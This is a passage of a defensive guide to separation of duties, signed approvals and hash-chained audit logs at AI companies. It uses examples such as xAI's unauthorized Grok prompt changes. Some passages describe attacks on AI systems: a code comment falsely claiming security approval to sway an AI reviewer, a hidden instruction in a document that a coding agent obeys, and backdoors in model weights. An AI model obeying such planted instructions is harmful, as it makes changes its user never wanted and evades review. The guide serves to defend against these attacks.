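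The US government's catalogue of security controls, NIST SP 800-53, includes separation of duties as control AC-5. An organisation must document which duties it separates and set access rights to match. In its discussion of the control, NIST SP 800-53 advises that staff who administer access rights should not also administer the audit, which in the example company means keeping Dev's job separate from Cho's. The organisation chooses which duties to separate, so it can comply with the wording of AC-5 and still divide the rights badly.

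### Fixed roles and the per-change rule

A company can separate duties by role or by change. With fixed roles, an engineer assigned to write changes may never approve or deploy any. With a per-change rule, any engineer may write or approve changes, but nobody may approve their own.

Fixed roles are easier to audit because an auditor needs only the list of rights. They fail when people accumulate rights over the years, for example when someone moves to the deployment team and nobody removes their write access. They also require enough staff to fill every role.

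The per-change rule suits a team whose members all write code, but it fails if someone can use two accounts to pass for two people. Two friends can also approve each other's work without reading it and still follow the rule.

A sensible arrangement separates the writer from the approver on each change, and gives the jobs of running the log and managing accounts to fixed people. Fixed roles matter for the log because someone who could edit it for even one day could remove the evidence of everything they did before.

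### Enforcing the rule in a release pipeline

A written ban on self-approval does little if the servers accept whatever a deployer sends. The release pipeline, the programs that carry a change from the repository to the servers, must reject any change that lacks a valid approval.

Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how the company separates those who write code from those who deploy it. Borg starts and supervises programs on Google's servers, and Binary Authorization is the check that a program must pass before it starts.

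1. An engineer proposes a change. At least one other engineer reviews and approves it, and the owners of the affected system must agree.
2. An isolated build system compiles the source. It also signs a provenance statement, which lists the sources, the build settings and the hash of the finished program.
3. An employee asks Borg to run the program under a service identity, an account that belongs to a program rather than a person.
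4. Borg checks the program and its settings against the policy for that identity. Only if they comply does it issue the credentials the program needs to communicate with other services.

The last step applies even to employees with the right to deploy. In the example company, Cho could therefore decide when an approved release goes into service but not what it contains. Google reviews settings the same way as code, so Cho couldn't turn off a filter with a command-line option either. Changing the policy also requires a reviewed code change, so an engineer can't quietly relax the rule to get around it.

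Google repeats the check on running programs at least once a day and keeps the source code for at least 18 months. Google Cloud recommends several independent rules. A company might require that its central pipeline built the release, that a scanner examined it, and that testers approved it. An attacker who takes over the scanner must still satisfy the other two rules.

Google's exceptions include the iterative development of machine-learning code, which it considers a poor fit for human review before deployment. It uses alternative controls instead, but the document doesn't specify them. Google designed the system mainly to protect user data, which an experiment may never touch. The exception is awkward for AI companies, however, because an insider who wants to plant a backdoor may find experimental training code the ideal place. A company can let researchers experiment freely and still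 require a full review before any resulting model becomes a candidate for release.

### Source and build requirements in SLSA

Google has put the main concepts of its system into an open specification called Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA). Version 1.2 (SLSA, 2025), released in November 2025, added requirements for source code to the existing ones for builds.

There are four source levels. Level 1 requires a version control system, and Level 2 requires a permanent history with evidence of who changed what. Level 3 requires the repository to enforce the organisation's own rules. At Level 4, two trusted people must agree to every change to a protected branch, the version of the code from which a company makes its releases.

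SLSA's *Source* also closes several loopholes in a simple two-person rule. Under such a rule, Ana could get Ben's approval for a harmless edit and then delete the sentence about addresses before merging. Level 4 prevents this by requiring approval of the final version. It also limits each approval to one context, so Ana can't get approval to change a test chatbot and then copy the change to the real one. The repository must also show reviewers clearly what a change would do, so that Ana can't get one approved because Ben couldn't read it.

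Model weights are difficult to present clearly, because Ben could learn nothing from a list of several hundred billion changed numbers. SLSA recommends, but does not require, a display that people can understand for changes other than plain text. Ben can instead review the training code, the list of data files and the test results, but he is then trusting the record of the training run.

SLSA treats a rule as continuously enforced only from the revision where enforcement began. If an administrator turns off the review requirement for ten minutes and someone merges a change without review, the period of continuous enforcement starts over. Anyone who checks the history can see the lapse.

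The build levels deal with tampering after approval. At Build Level 1, a package comes with a provenance statement, but an insider can easily forge it. At Level 2, a hosted build platform signs the statement, which according to SLSA should deter employees who could lose their jobs. Level 3 keeps the signing key away from the build steps that engineers write, so Ana can't add a step that takes the key and signs a false statement. SLSA requires this evidence because access lists alone are unreliable. A list may be correct at first, but it almost always gains more people over time.

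### Approving a hash and deploying it

Lit Protocol, a company whose service runs inside a hardware-protected environment, separates approving a release from deploying it. To approve a release, two of four signers add its hash to a list on a public blockchain. To deploy it, an automated build pushes the release and restarts the server. A key service then gives the server its secret keys only if the release's hash is on the list. An unapproved release can start, but it can't serve customers without the keys.

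Before approving a release, each signer is supposed to confirm that it came from reviewed source code, recompute its hash and read the differences from the current release. Lit Protocol warns that a hash is only 32 bytes long, and that approving it blindly would defeat the purpose of requiring signers' approval.

The design has no waiting period, so the other two signers may have no time to object. Old hashes stay on the list until two signers remove them. This allows a quick return to an earlier release when a new one fails, but it would also let a deployer bring back a version with a known weakness without asking anyone. A separate company, Phala, controls the list of operating systems the service may use. Two of its three signers can change that list, so an assessment of who could tamper with the service has to include Phala's signers.

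### The smallest group that can ship and hide a change

One way to judge a division of rights is to find the smallest group of people who could deploy a change without any honest person's approval and then remove the evidence. Between them, they need the rights to write, approve and deploy the change and to edit the log.

Suppose the example company starts with a loose arrangement in which Ana can write and approve, Ben can approve and deploy, and Cho can deploy and edit the log without leaving a trace. Only Ana can write and only Cho can edit the log, so any group that makes a change and hides it must include both. They need no one else, because Ana can also approve and Cho can also deploy.

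Now the company bars self-approval. Ana can no longer approve her own change, and Cho has no right to approve anything, so they need Ben, which makes the smallest group three people.

Dev has none of the four rights, but he can issue credentials in anyone's name. He can write as Ana, approve as Ben, then deploy and edit the log as Cho. When the calculation includes him, the smallest group that can use all four rights is therefore one person.

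| Arrangement | Smallest group | How the group succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Servers accept anything a deployer sends | Cho | Deploys an altered text and deletes the entry |
| Servers require approval, and authors may approve their own changes | Ana and Cho | Ana writes and approves, Cho deploys and edits the log |
| Authors may not approve their own changes | Ana, Ben and Cho | Ben supplies the approval |
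| The same rule, but Dev can issue anyone's credentials | Dev | Acts as all three |

Even if a second administrator had to agree to each new credential, the two administrators could together do what otherwise takes Ana, Ben and Cho. To require three people again, the company has to make Ben's approval depend on something the administrators can't issue.

Shipping a change may take fewer people than shipping it and hiding it. If self-approval is barred, Ana and Ben can still ship a change without Cho, because Ben can both approve and deploy it, but the log would keep their names. If the company also barred people from deploying changes they had approved, Ana and Ben would need Cho just to ship the change.

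A program can easily do the calculation by testing every pair and group of three against the company's access lists. Among 200 employees there are 19,900 pairs and 1,313,400 groups of three. The lists must include everyone who can change the pipeline's rules, use the signing key or replace files in storage. SLSA defines an administrator as someone who can perform privileged operations such as changing the history or the security policies, so any administrator who can do this alone may be a group of one.

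### The xAI prompt changes of 2025

The May 2025 change to Grok's system prompt was the second that year that xAI blamed on an employee acting without approval. Both changes affected Grok's answers on the social network X.

xAI left Grok's prompt open to inspection, and in February users found an instruction in it to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee who thought the change would help had made it without asking anyone for confirmation. The employee had come from OpenAI and, in Babuschkin's view, had not yet absorbed xAI's culture. xAI removed the instruction after users pointed it out. Babuschkin said that Musk, who owns the company, was not involved, and that "the system is working as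 it should".

People found the change because the prompt was open, but only after it had affected Grok's answers. If Babuschkin's account is right, one employee could ship a change alone. Knowing the company's culture better might have discouraged this employee, but it would not have stopped someone who meant harm.

The second change came at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists questions about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match. xAI said the modification had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, violating the company's internal policies and core values.

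This time xAI said it already had a review process for prompt changes and that someone had circumvented it. According to Neowin (2025), the company did not disclose who. Engadget adds that xAI did not say what happened to the staff involved.

xAI announced three measures. It would add checks to prevent employees from changing the prompt without review, publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on each change, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

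Only the added checks could prevent another change of this kind, and they work only if the servers reject unapproved prompts. If the May review had been a condition of deployment, the insider would have needed an accomplice, another person's credentials or control of the pipeline. Publication helps outsiders notice a change, as it did in February. But publishing a prompt doesn't prove that the live one matches it, and the published version may omit the text that fills the template's variables.

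Both accounts come from xAI, which had an interest in attributing the changes to individuals. Outsiders had no independent record of who had approved what, so they couldn't confirm the explanation or rule out an order from management.

### Collusion

Separation of duties forces a dishonest employee to find an accomplice, and data on workplace fraud suggest that many find one. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (ACFE, 2026) analyses 2,402 cases that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

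| Perpetrators | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

Nearly half the frauds involved collusion, and losses rose with the size of the group. ACFE suggests that groups do more damage partly because they can work together to get round controls. The accomplices were often outsiders, such as vendors and customers, so counting only employees would miss some of them.

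The figures don't show that half of all insider tampering with AI systems would involve a group. Each investigator described the largest case they had worked on, which may overstate the share of collusion if groups commit larger frauds. Fraud also produces money to share, while an engineer with a grievance may have nothing to offer an accomplice. The survey also leaves out frauds that people abandoned because they couldn't find a partner, which are the ones that separation of duties prevents.

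Clark and Wilson recognised that collusion defeats separation of duties, and proposed choosing the people for a task at random. Suppose Ana has one accomplice among ten possible reviewers. She would choose the accomplice if she could, but random assignment gives her only a one in ten chance of getting them. The pipeline should keep the same reviewer when an author withdraws and resubmits a change, because ten random assignments would give Ana a 65 per cent chance of getting the accomplice at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰).

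### Cursory review

Ana doesn't need an accomplice if Ben approves changes without noticing what they do. Experiments suggest that even attentive reviewers miss a lot. For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. None found all seven, and more experienced reviewers weren't necessarily better.

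In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021), Braz, Fregnan and colleagues studied a common flaw, the failure to check what users type. Of 146 participants, 60 couldn't find the flaw even after the researchers had warned them about it. If two reviewers each independently missed such a flaw 41 per cent of the time, both would miss it 17 per cent of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because a flaw that is hard for one person to see tends to be hard for another.

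These experiments used ordinary programming mistakes. Detection rates for deliberate tampering may well be lower, because an insider can choose where to hide a change, how to describe it and when to submit it, such as late on a Friday. A deleted sentence in a policy text is easier to see than a flaw in code, but only if the reviewer reads that part of the change.

In a later experiment with 150 participants (*Less is More*, 2022), Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect a vulnerability. Adding a checklist brought no significant further benefit.

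The example company could require policy text changes to be submitted separately from code changes, so that Ana can't hide the deletion in a long edit. The pipeline could highlight any removed rule and require Ben to confirm that he meant to approve its removal. It could also prompt the new version of the chatbot for a customer's address a hundred times, in different ways, and block the release if the chatbot gives one. Ana must not be able to change that test in the same edit.

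### Emergency access

When a service fails at night, waiting for a reviewer may prolong the outage. Google therefore lets a developer override its deployment check with an emergency flag, even for code that nobody has reviewed. The developer must give a justification, which the system records with a reference to a snapshot of the code. The system also notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service.

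The emergency flag lets one person deploy a change alone, but it doesn't make the change easy to hide. In the example company, Cho could claim an emergency and deploy an altered policy text. He could delete his log entry afterwards, but not the messages that two other teams had already received. The system must therefore send these messages before the change takes effect. Someone must also read them promptly, because an altered chatbot can reach many customers overnight.

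A chatbot company can often give its emergency staff narrower powers. Most faults in a new release can be fixed by returning to the previous one, and a serious fault may justify taking the chatbot offline. The company can approve and sign a fallback release in advance and let one person activate it. Deploying any other code would still require a second person, who could be on call. Any emergency change should expire after a few hours unless a reviewer approves it, because a temporary exception may otherwise become permanent.

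An insider may also cause the emergency. If Cho can break the service and then repair it with code of his choice, the written justification will correctly report an outage but omit that he caused it. Investigators should examine the cause of the outage as well as the repair.

### Executive override

Banerjee and Aarne worry about executives' power to override security controls, but fraud data suggest that other staff override controls too. ACFE's investigators named an override of existing controls as the main weakness in 19 per cent of cases, and the share was about the same whether the perpetrator was an employee, a manager or an executive. Executives caused much larger losses, however, with a median of $475,000 against $50,000 for employees. They also received no internal punishment in 12 per cent of cases, against 2 per cent for employees.

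The company can deny executives deployment rights, so that a chief executive who wants a secret change has to ask people who have them. More people then know about the change, but the smallest-group calculation overstates the protection. It counts Ana, Ben and Cho as three people, yet all three may obey the same instruction because the same person can dismiss them.

A stronger arrangement gives one of the required approvals to someone the executive can't dismiss, such as an outside auditor or a customer. Lit Protocol lets customers who run its software themselves appoint their own signers, and a new release takes effect on their servers only when those signers approve it. These customers can also impose a waiting period. These measures delay releases, and an outside approver who doesn't understand the product may sign whatever arrives.

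### Small teams

Fixed roles for writing, approving, deploying, running the log and managing accounts would need five people, and more to cover holidays. A team of two can still follow the per-change rule by reviewing each other's work. An outside firm can keep the log so that neither can edit it.

If a release needs approval from any two of four signers, it can go ahead while the other two are away. The larger pool also creates more possible pairs that could collude, six instead of the one in a pool of two. Collusion still takes only two people, but an insider with three colleagues to approach has a better chance of finding a willing partner.

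A developer who works alone can't separate duties without outside help. SLSA recommends Source Level 2, which requires a permanent history but not a second reviewer, to organisations of any size. A sole developer can also wait between publishing a change and putting it into service so that customers or a part-time reviewer can object, but this helps only if someone looks at the change during the delay.

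### AI agents as authors and reviewers

AI models now write much of the code that these rules cover. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that its model Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May 2026. This self-reported figure doesn't measure how carefully people reviewed the code. If engineers still write as much code as before, an 80 per cent AI share means reviewers have five times as much to read.

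The per-change rule becomes ambiguous when Ana tells an agent what to write and then approves the result. The repository shows two names, the agent's and hers, but one person controlled both steps. The company should treat whoever instructed the agent as an author of the change and require someone else to approve it.

SLSA's Level 4 counts only humans as trusted persons, so if an agent submits a change, two different people have to review it. SLSA does let an organisation give a "trusted robot" a standing exception, for example to move code between repositories, provided that no single person can influence the robot's identity or code. A coding agent that follows one engineer's instructions fits that description poorly, even if nobody can alter its program, because the engineer can change what it does by giving it a new instruction.

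An AI reviewer is a useful addition to a human reviewer because it can read every line of a long change without getting tired, but it is a weak substitute for one. If the same model writes and reviews a change, it may miss its own mistakes, and a backdoor in its weights could affect both steps. Copies of one model should therefore count as a single insider in the smallest-group calculation, however many accounts they use.

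A reviewer based on another company's model is less likely to share the same backdoor, but Ana can still try to manipulate it. She could write in a code comment that the security team has already approved the deletion, which might lead the model to accept it. The pipeline can reduce this risk by letting the AI reviewer block a change or flag it for a closer look, but letting only a person approve it. Manipulating the model would then help Ana only if Ben also missed the deletion.

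## Tying each action to an authenticated person

Separation of duties fails if Ana can approve her own change from a second account, so the company needs to reliably link each account to one person.

The second account can be an automated one. GitHub, the website where many companies store their code, can run automated jobs whenever someone proposes a change. GitHub (2022) added a setting to stop these jobs from approving changes, because a user could otherwise meet the approval requirement without review by anyone else. To avoid breaking existing workflows, GitHub still allowed these approvals by default, so an administrator had to turn them off.

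### Accounts and phishing-resistant login

The company should give each employee one account and ban shared accounts. If Dev needs a separate account for administrative work, the pipeline must treat both accounts as belonging to the same person. An early version of the SLSA specification defined strong authentication as a login that maps back to a specific person and resists credential theft.

A password can't tie an action to a particular operator, because anyone who learns it can log in as that operator. Adding a code from the operator's phone helps, but an intruder can still send the operator to a fake login page, wait for them to type both, and pass them to the real site within seconds. NIST's *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the US standards agency's SP 800-63-4 guidelines, doesn't count typed codes as phishing-resistant, because nothing ties a code to the session in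 which the user types it. NIST also rejects phone prompts that only ask the user to approve a login, since attackers have sent people so many that some approved one to make them stop.

A hardware security key avoids the problem by checking the site's address:

1. When Ben registers the device, it creates a private key for the real site's domain name and gives the site the matching public key.
2. At each login, the site sends a random number.
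3. Ben's browser tells the device which domain he is visiting, and the device signs the random number with the private key for that domain.
4. The site checks the signature with the public key.

On a fake site the domain is different, so the device has no matching key to sign with, even if Ben notices nothing wrong.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) define three levels of authentication. The middle level requires two factors, such as a password and a code, and the site must offer a phishing-resistant option. The highest level requires phishing resistance and a private key that can't leave its hardware. The hardware requirement rules out passkeys that synchronise between a user's devices, because synchronising copies the private key. Requiring the highest level is sensible for anyone who can approve releases, deploy them or administer accounts.

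### Fresh authentication and signed approvals

A login shows who started a session, but someone else may be at the keyboard an hour later. Under NIST's highest authentication assurance level, a session ends after 12 hours, or after 15 minutes without activity. Fifteen minutes is long enough for a colleague to use an unlocked laptop, so the pipeline should ask for a fresh login before every approval, deployment or account change. The login should also require a deliberate act, such as pressing a button on the security key, so that malware can't silently use a key left plugged in.

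A fresh login shows that Ben was present but not what he approved. If the record contains only "release 41 approved", Cho could rebuild release 41 with an altered policy text and claim that Ben approved it. Ben should sign the release's root hash, which matches only the files he reviewed. The signed message should also state the action, the destination and an expiry time, so that nobody can reuse his approval for a test server on the live server.

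Payment systems use a similar method. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's protocol for purchases by AI agents uses a hash to tie the user's signed authorisation to the contents of the transaction. Other researchers have proposed making each authorisation valid only once, to prevent an attacker from replaying it. A release approval needs the same protection, because Cho could otherwise reuse an old one to bring back a version the company has withdrawn.

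The pipeline can combine login and approval by including the release hash in the message that Ben's security key signs. Most security keys have no screen, so Ben relies on his computer to show him the right hash, and malware could display one hash and submit another. To catch this, the pipeline can send the hash it received to Ben's phone and hold the release until he confirms that it matches the one on his computer.

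### Removing leavers

The engineer in the Beijing deletion case used an old password that still worked after his department had lost its rights. NIST requires organisations to invalidate a person's login credentials promptly once that person is no longer eligible for access. Disabling the account may not be enough, so the company must also end open sessions, cancel access tokens, and replace any service passwords the leaver could have copied. It should do the same when someone changes jobs within the company.

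When someone leaves, their public key should stay on file, marked with the date it stopped being valid. Without the key, nobody can check the releases they approved.

### Claimed and proven authors in Git

Every Git commit, a saved set of changes, records an author's name and email address, but the person making the commit can type anything in those fields. Sharma and Kancherla (2025), in *On the Prevalence and Usage of Commit Signing on GitHub*, explain how an attacker can copy a victim's name and address from a public project, enter them in their own Git settings, and upload a commit. GitHub matches the address to the victim's account and displays the victim as the author. The commit doesn't appear in the victim's activity overview, so the victim may never find out. In 2021 attackers added malicious commits to the source code of PHP, a widely used programming language, under the names of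 legitimate users.

In the same way, Ana could blame Ben for deleting the sentence about addresses. The server may still have recorded which account uploaded the commit, and Sharma and Kancherla suggest using GitHub's log of such events to identify the real source.

A signed commit is better evidence, because Ana can't produce a signature with Ben's private key. GitHub labels a correctly signed commit "Verified". But it doesn't label an unsigned commit unless the supposed author has turned on an optional warning, so a reader can easily overlook a forgery. A company should configure its repository to reject unsigned commits.

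Few developers sign their commits. Sharma and Kancherla found that about 10 per cent of commits to 60 popular open-source projects over five years were verified. The share was 28 per cent in security projects and under 3 per cent in machine-learning projects. Private companies may do better, but these figures suggest that an AI company can't assume its engineers already sign their commits.

A signature may also identify a website rather than a person. *Claimed or Attested?* (Mockus, 2026) examined 5.87 billion commits and found that 17.59 per cent were signed. GitHub signs edits made on its website with its own key, and Mockus linked that key to more than 30 million authors. Only 0.74 per cent of all authors had a personal key. Some of those keys seem to have two owners. Of the 86,929 keys that had signed for exactly two author names, 23,156 had signed for two authors whose names and email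 addresses had nothing in common. Mockus treats each of these keys as shared by two people, although one person using a pseudonym would look the same.

Signatures made by the website also require trusting whoever runs it. Sharma and Kancherla point out that someone who controls the Git server can alter an edit before the server signs it, and the altered edit will still appear as verified. If a company runs its own Git server, that person may be an employee.

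### What a signature can prove to an outsider

Suppose the company dismisses Ben for approving the altered policy text, and he denies it. A MAC on the approval wouldn't prove who made it if Cho runs the server that checks the MAC, because Cho would then have the same key as Ben.

In *aiAuthZ*, Kodathala (2026) presents a gateway he designed to check the actions AI agents request, which identifies their users with message authentication codes (MACs). He acknowledges that the gateway's records can convince the company that operates it, but not an outside adjudicator who distrusts the company. He chose MACs for speed, and says that digital signatures would provide the missing proof but would add delay and key-management work. The delay hardly matters for release approvals, which may happen a few times a day.

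If Ben had used a private key held only in his own device, Cho couldn't have made the signature. Security engineers call this property non-repudiation, meaning the signer can't credibly deny the act. But the mathematics proves only that someone used the key. Ben may have lent his device and PIN to a colleague, and NIST concedes that very few technical controls can prevent deliberate sharing. Malware may have misled him about what he was signing. Dev may have registered a second device in Ben's name, in which case Ben had no part in the signature.

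Ruling out these explanations requires other records, including when and how each device was registered and which computer each signature came from. A system that the signer doesn't control must also record when each signature arrives. Without that record, if Ben reports his device stolen on Friday, the thief could sign an approval and date it Thursday, or Ben could disown an approval he really gave on Thursday by claiming that the thief backdated it.

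### Tracing a deploy-bot entry to a person

Suppose the chatbot starts giving out addresses overnight, and the log contains one entry for those hours: "02:14, deploy, deploy-bot". Deploy-bot is the service account the pipeline uses for every deployment, so an investigator can't tell from the entry whether it was Ben, Cho or someone who had copied the bot's password. The investigator would need five fields to trace the change to a person.

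| Field | Example of a useful value | What is unknown if the field is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Requester | Cho, with his signed request | Who told the bot to deploy |
| Approver | Ben, with his signature over a release hash | Whether anyone else agreed, and to which files |
| Agent | Deploy-bot, with its version and the machine it ran on | Whether the real bot acted or someone used its password elsewhere |
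| Session | Cho's login at 02:09, with the device and computer he used | Whether Cho was there or someone had taken over his open session |
| Release hash | The root hash of the files deployed | Which policy text went into service |

The fields are most useful together. If Cho says he deployed exactly what Ben approved, the investigator can compare the deployed hash with the one Ben signed. If they differ, the pipeline should have refused the release, so the investigator must find out who bypassed the check. If they match, Ben approved the altered text, and the investigator must find out whether he knew what it contained. If Cho says he was asleep, the session record shows whether someone logged in with his security key at 02:09 or used a session he had left open that afternoon.

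The bot must not be able to fill in the names itself. If a script copies "Cho" from a settings file, the requester field is no more reliable than the author field in Git. In Kodathala's gateway, an agent program's password identifies only the program. The gateway identifies the user from the latest message with a valid tag, and the program must cite that message whenever it requests an action. In the example company, the log should store Cho's signed request and Ben's signed approval so that an investigator can check both.

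### Shared and service accounts

If five engineers know deploy-bot's password, any of them can deploy without being identified. Changing the password when one of them leaves doesn't show which of the other four made a later deployment.

It would be better to keep the password from all of them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called SUDP in which a custodian program holds the credentials. The user approves a standard description of an operation, and the custodian checks the approval and carries out that operation. The paper discusses AI agents, but a company could use the same design for its engineers. Cho could then ask for a deployment but couldn't log in as the bot. Whoever administers the custodian could still misuse the password, so that person shouldn't also approve releases or run the log.

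### Stolen sessions

After Ben logs in, his browser stores a cookie, a secret value that it sends with every request so that he doesn't have to log in again. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to act as Ben until the session ends. His security key doesn't prevent this, because the theft happens after the login. NIST accepts cookies as a way to continue a session but not as a way to authenticate.

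Short sessions limit how long a thief can use a stolen session cookie. Signed approvals offer more protection, because a thief who has an operator's cookie but not their security key can read the operator's pages but can't approve a release. This works only if every sensitive action requires a signature, including registering a new security key. Otherwise, the thief could use the cookie to register their own key and then sign as the operator.

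### Account recovery and identity administrators

People lose security keys, so every company needs a way to restore access. An insider may find the recovery process easier to attack than login. Dev could claim that Ben had lost his device, then register a replacement on Ben's account and keep it.

NIST's strictest account recovery rule, which covers only people who enrolled at the highest level of identity checking, requires comparing a biometric, such as a fingerprint, with a sample taken when the person enrolled on site. For everyone else, an account with the strongest login has the same recovery requirements as one with a middle-level login. Giving each employee two security keys at the start reduces the need for recovery, because someone who loses one can use the other to register a replacement.

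NIST also requires notifying the account's owner after every recovery and whenever someone adds a new way to log in. For the strongest accounts, a recovery notice must also go by post if a postal address is on file. These notices would alert Ben unless Dev can first replace Ben's addresses with his own. The company can require a second administrator for such changes, and make a newly registered device wait a day before approving releases.

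The company can also stop relying on the identity system for release approvals. The program that checks approvals can keep its own list of approvers' public keys and require signatures from two existing approvers to change it. Dev could still reset Ben's password and log in as him, but he couldn't make a signature that the program would accept, so he could no longer approve a release alone.

### AI agents with a person's credentials

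When Ana lets a coding agent use her account, the log records its actions as hers. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) calls this impersonation and recommends explicit delegation instead. The agent then gets an access token that names Ana as the user and the agent as acting for her, so an investigator can separate what Ana did herself from what her agent did.

An agent needs such a credential because little else can identify it. *AI Identity* (2026) points out that an agent has no face or fingerprint, and that its behaviour can't identify it either, because it may act differently each time it gets the same prompt.

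The token should also limit what the agent may do. Ana's agent might have permission to propose changes to one repository for an hour, but not to approve or deploy them. If it passes work to a second agent, the second should get no more authority than the first, and the log should record both agents. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes a formal result that one unverifiable agent in such a chain undermines verification of every agent after it. The pipeline should therefore reject a request if any link back to a person is missing.

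Kodathala tested how much it helps to know whose authority an agent is using. He reconstructed nine cases from a study of agents that people had manipulated. His full gateway blocked all nine, while a simplified version that checked the requested action but not the user blocked four. The simplified version missed the five cases in which someone posed as the agent's owner, because it couldn't tell the impostor from the owner. Kodathala created both versions, so the test illustrates the value of checking identity but doesn't rank competing products.

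Identity checks can't stop an agent that someone has tricked into misusing its user's rights. If a document contains a hidden instruction to delete the sentence about addresses, and Ana's agent obeys it, the request will carry Ana's valid credentials. The log will correctly trace the change to her agent, but she may not have wanted it or known about it. The company should keep the agent's instructions and the documents it read, which may show what prompted the change.

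GitHub applies the two-person rule to its coding agent, Copilot. When someone asks Copilot for a change, that person's approval of the change doesn't count. However, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) describes a new option, off by default, that lets Copilot's own approval count. If a project requires only one approval, Ana could then write a change herself and have Copilot approve it, with no second person involved. A company that uses this option should require one more approval than before.

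## Writing the hash-chained audit file

Signed approvals and login records can settle a dispute only if nobody has altered them. In a hash-chained audit file, an insider who edits an entry must also recompute every later hash to hide the change.

### What an entry contains

Each entry records one event. When Cho deploys a release in the example company, the log might gain this entry:

| Field | Example | Purpose |
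|---|---|---|
| Sequence number | 58 | Fixes the order and exposes gaps |
| Time | 02:14:09 UTC on 7 October 2026 | Lets an investigator match the entry with other records |
| Actor | Cho, through deploy-bot | Ties the event to a person |
| Action | Deploy to the live servers | States what the actor did |
| Release hash | The root hash of the release | Identifies the exact code, weights and policy text |
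| Outcome | Succeeded | Separates completed actions from failed ones |
| Previous hash | The hash of entry 57 | Links the entry to everything before it |

The log program computes the entry's hash from all these fields and stores it beside them. "Cho, through deploy-bot" is shorthand for the details that trace a deployment to a person, including Cho's signed request and Ben's signed approval. The log program should supply the time, because Cho could set back the clock on his own computer. Clocks can differ even when nobody has tampered with them, so the order of events comes from the sequence numbers.

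*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) argues that a log should cover approvals and waivers as well as technical events. In its hypothetical example, a bank's chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage, and months later the bank needs to know which model, prompt templates and feature flags were live that day, and who approved them. In many companies those facts are scattered across build logs, settings files and emails. If the log has an entry with the root hash of a complete manifest, the bank can answer most of the technical questions at once.

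Refused requests belong in the log too, since a run of them may be the first sign of an insider testing the controls. *Names Are Not Objects* (2026) describes a broker program that carries out approved operations for AI coding agents and logs every refused or pending request.

### How each hash covers the one before it

The hash of entry *i* follows the rule

h_i = H(h_(i−1), entry_i)

Here H is a hash function such as SHA-256, h_(i−1) is the hash of the previous entry, and entry_i is the other fields of the new entry. The first entry has no predecessor, so the company chooses a fixed starting value, h_0. Bernstein's *HMAC-chained audit log*, the operator guide for a program that coordinates automated tasks, gives 64 zeros for h_0. The program opens a new file each day that continues from the last hash of the old one, so deleting an earlier day's file breaks the chain.

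The last hash, called the head, depends on every entry in the log. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of this 64-character hash can check the whole log up to that point.

### A chain worked by hand

A toy hash function makes the arithmetic visible. Suppose each entry is a single number v_i, and the rule is

h_i = (31·h_(i−1) + v_i) mod 997, with h_0 = 1

"Mod 997" means the remainder after dividing by 997. The entries are 12, 45, 7 and 88. The first hash is 31·1 + 12 = 43. The second is 31·43 + 45 = 1378, which leaves a remainder of 381. Continuing in the same way gives 851 and then the head, 547.

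| Entry | Original value | Original hash | Hash after changing 45 to 46 | Hash after also changing 7 to 973 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 2 | 45 | 381 | 382 | 382 |
| 3 | 7 | 851 | 882 | 851 |
| 4 | 88 | 547 | 511 | 547 |

Changing 45 to 46 changes every hash from there on, and the head becomes 511 instead of 547. Anyone who remembers the original head can tell something is wrong.

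But a second change restores the head to its original value. Raising entry 2 by 1 raises its hash by 1, which raises the next sum by 31. Lowering entry 3 by 31 cancels that increase. Entry 3 changes from 7 to −24, which is equivalent to 973 because the two differ by 997. The hash of entry 3 returns to 851, and the head returns to 547. The file now contains two false entries, and checking the head detects neither.

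The repair works because the toy function has a collision, two different inputs with the same hash: (381, 7) and (382, 973) both give 851. A forged history with the right head always requires a collision. If two different files have the same number of entries and the same head, we can find the collision by comparing them from the end. If the last entries or their previous hashes differ, two different inputs have produced the same head, which is a collision. If both match, the hashes one step earlier are also equal, and we can repeat the comparison there. Since the files differ somewhere, the comparison eventually reaches a collision.

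SHA-256 prevents this repair because nobody knows how to find a collision for it. The toy function can be broken with school algebra, and it has only 997 possible outputs, so guessing would soon succeed anyway.

### Checking the chain

The verifier starts with h_0 and reads the file from the first line:

1. Read the line and confirm that it is complete and has every required field.
2. Confirm that its sequence number is one more than the last.
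3. Confirm that its previous hash equals the hash stored in the line before it, or h_0 for the first line.
4. Recompute the entry's hash from its fields and compare the result with the stored hash.
5. After the last line, compare the head and the number of entries with a copy from outside the file.

The check that fails gives a clue to what happened:

| Failure | Likely cause |
|---|---|
| The last line is incomplete | The program crashed while writing it |
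| An earlier line is unreadable | Disk damage or a clumsy edit |
| A sequence number is missing | Someone deleted an entry |
| A sequence number appears twice | Two programs wrote at once, or someone inserted an entry |
| The previous hash doesn't match | Someone deleted, inserted or reordered entries, or edited the entry before and recomputed its hash |
| The entry's own hash doesn't match | Someone edited the entry and left its hash alone |
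| Only the head or the count differs from the outside copy | Someone cut off the end of the log or recomputed the chain |

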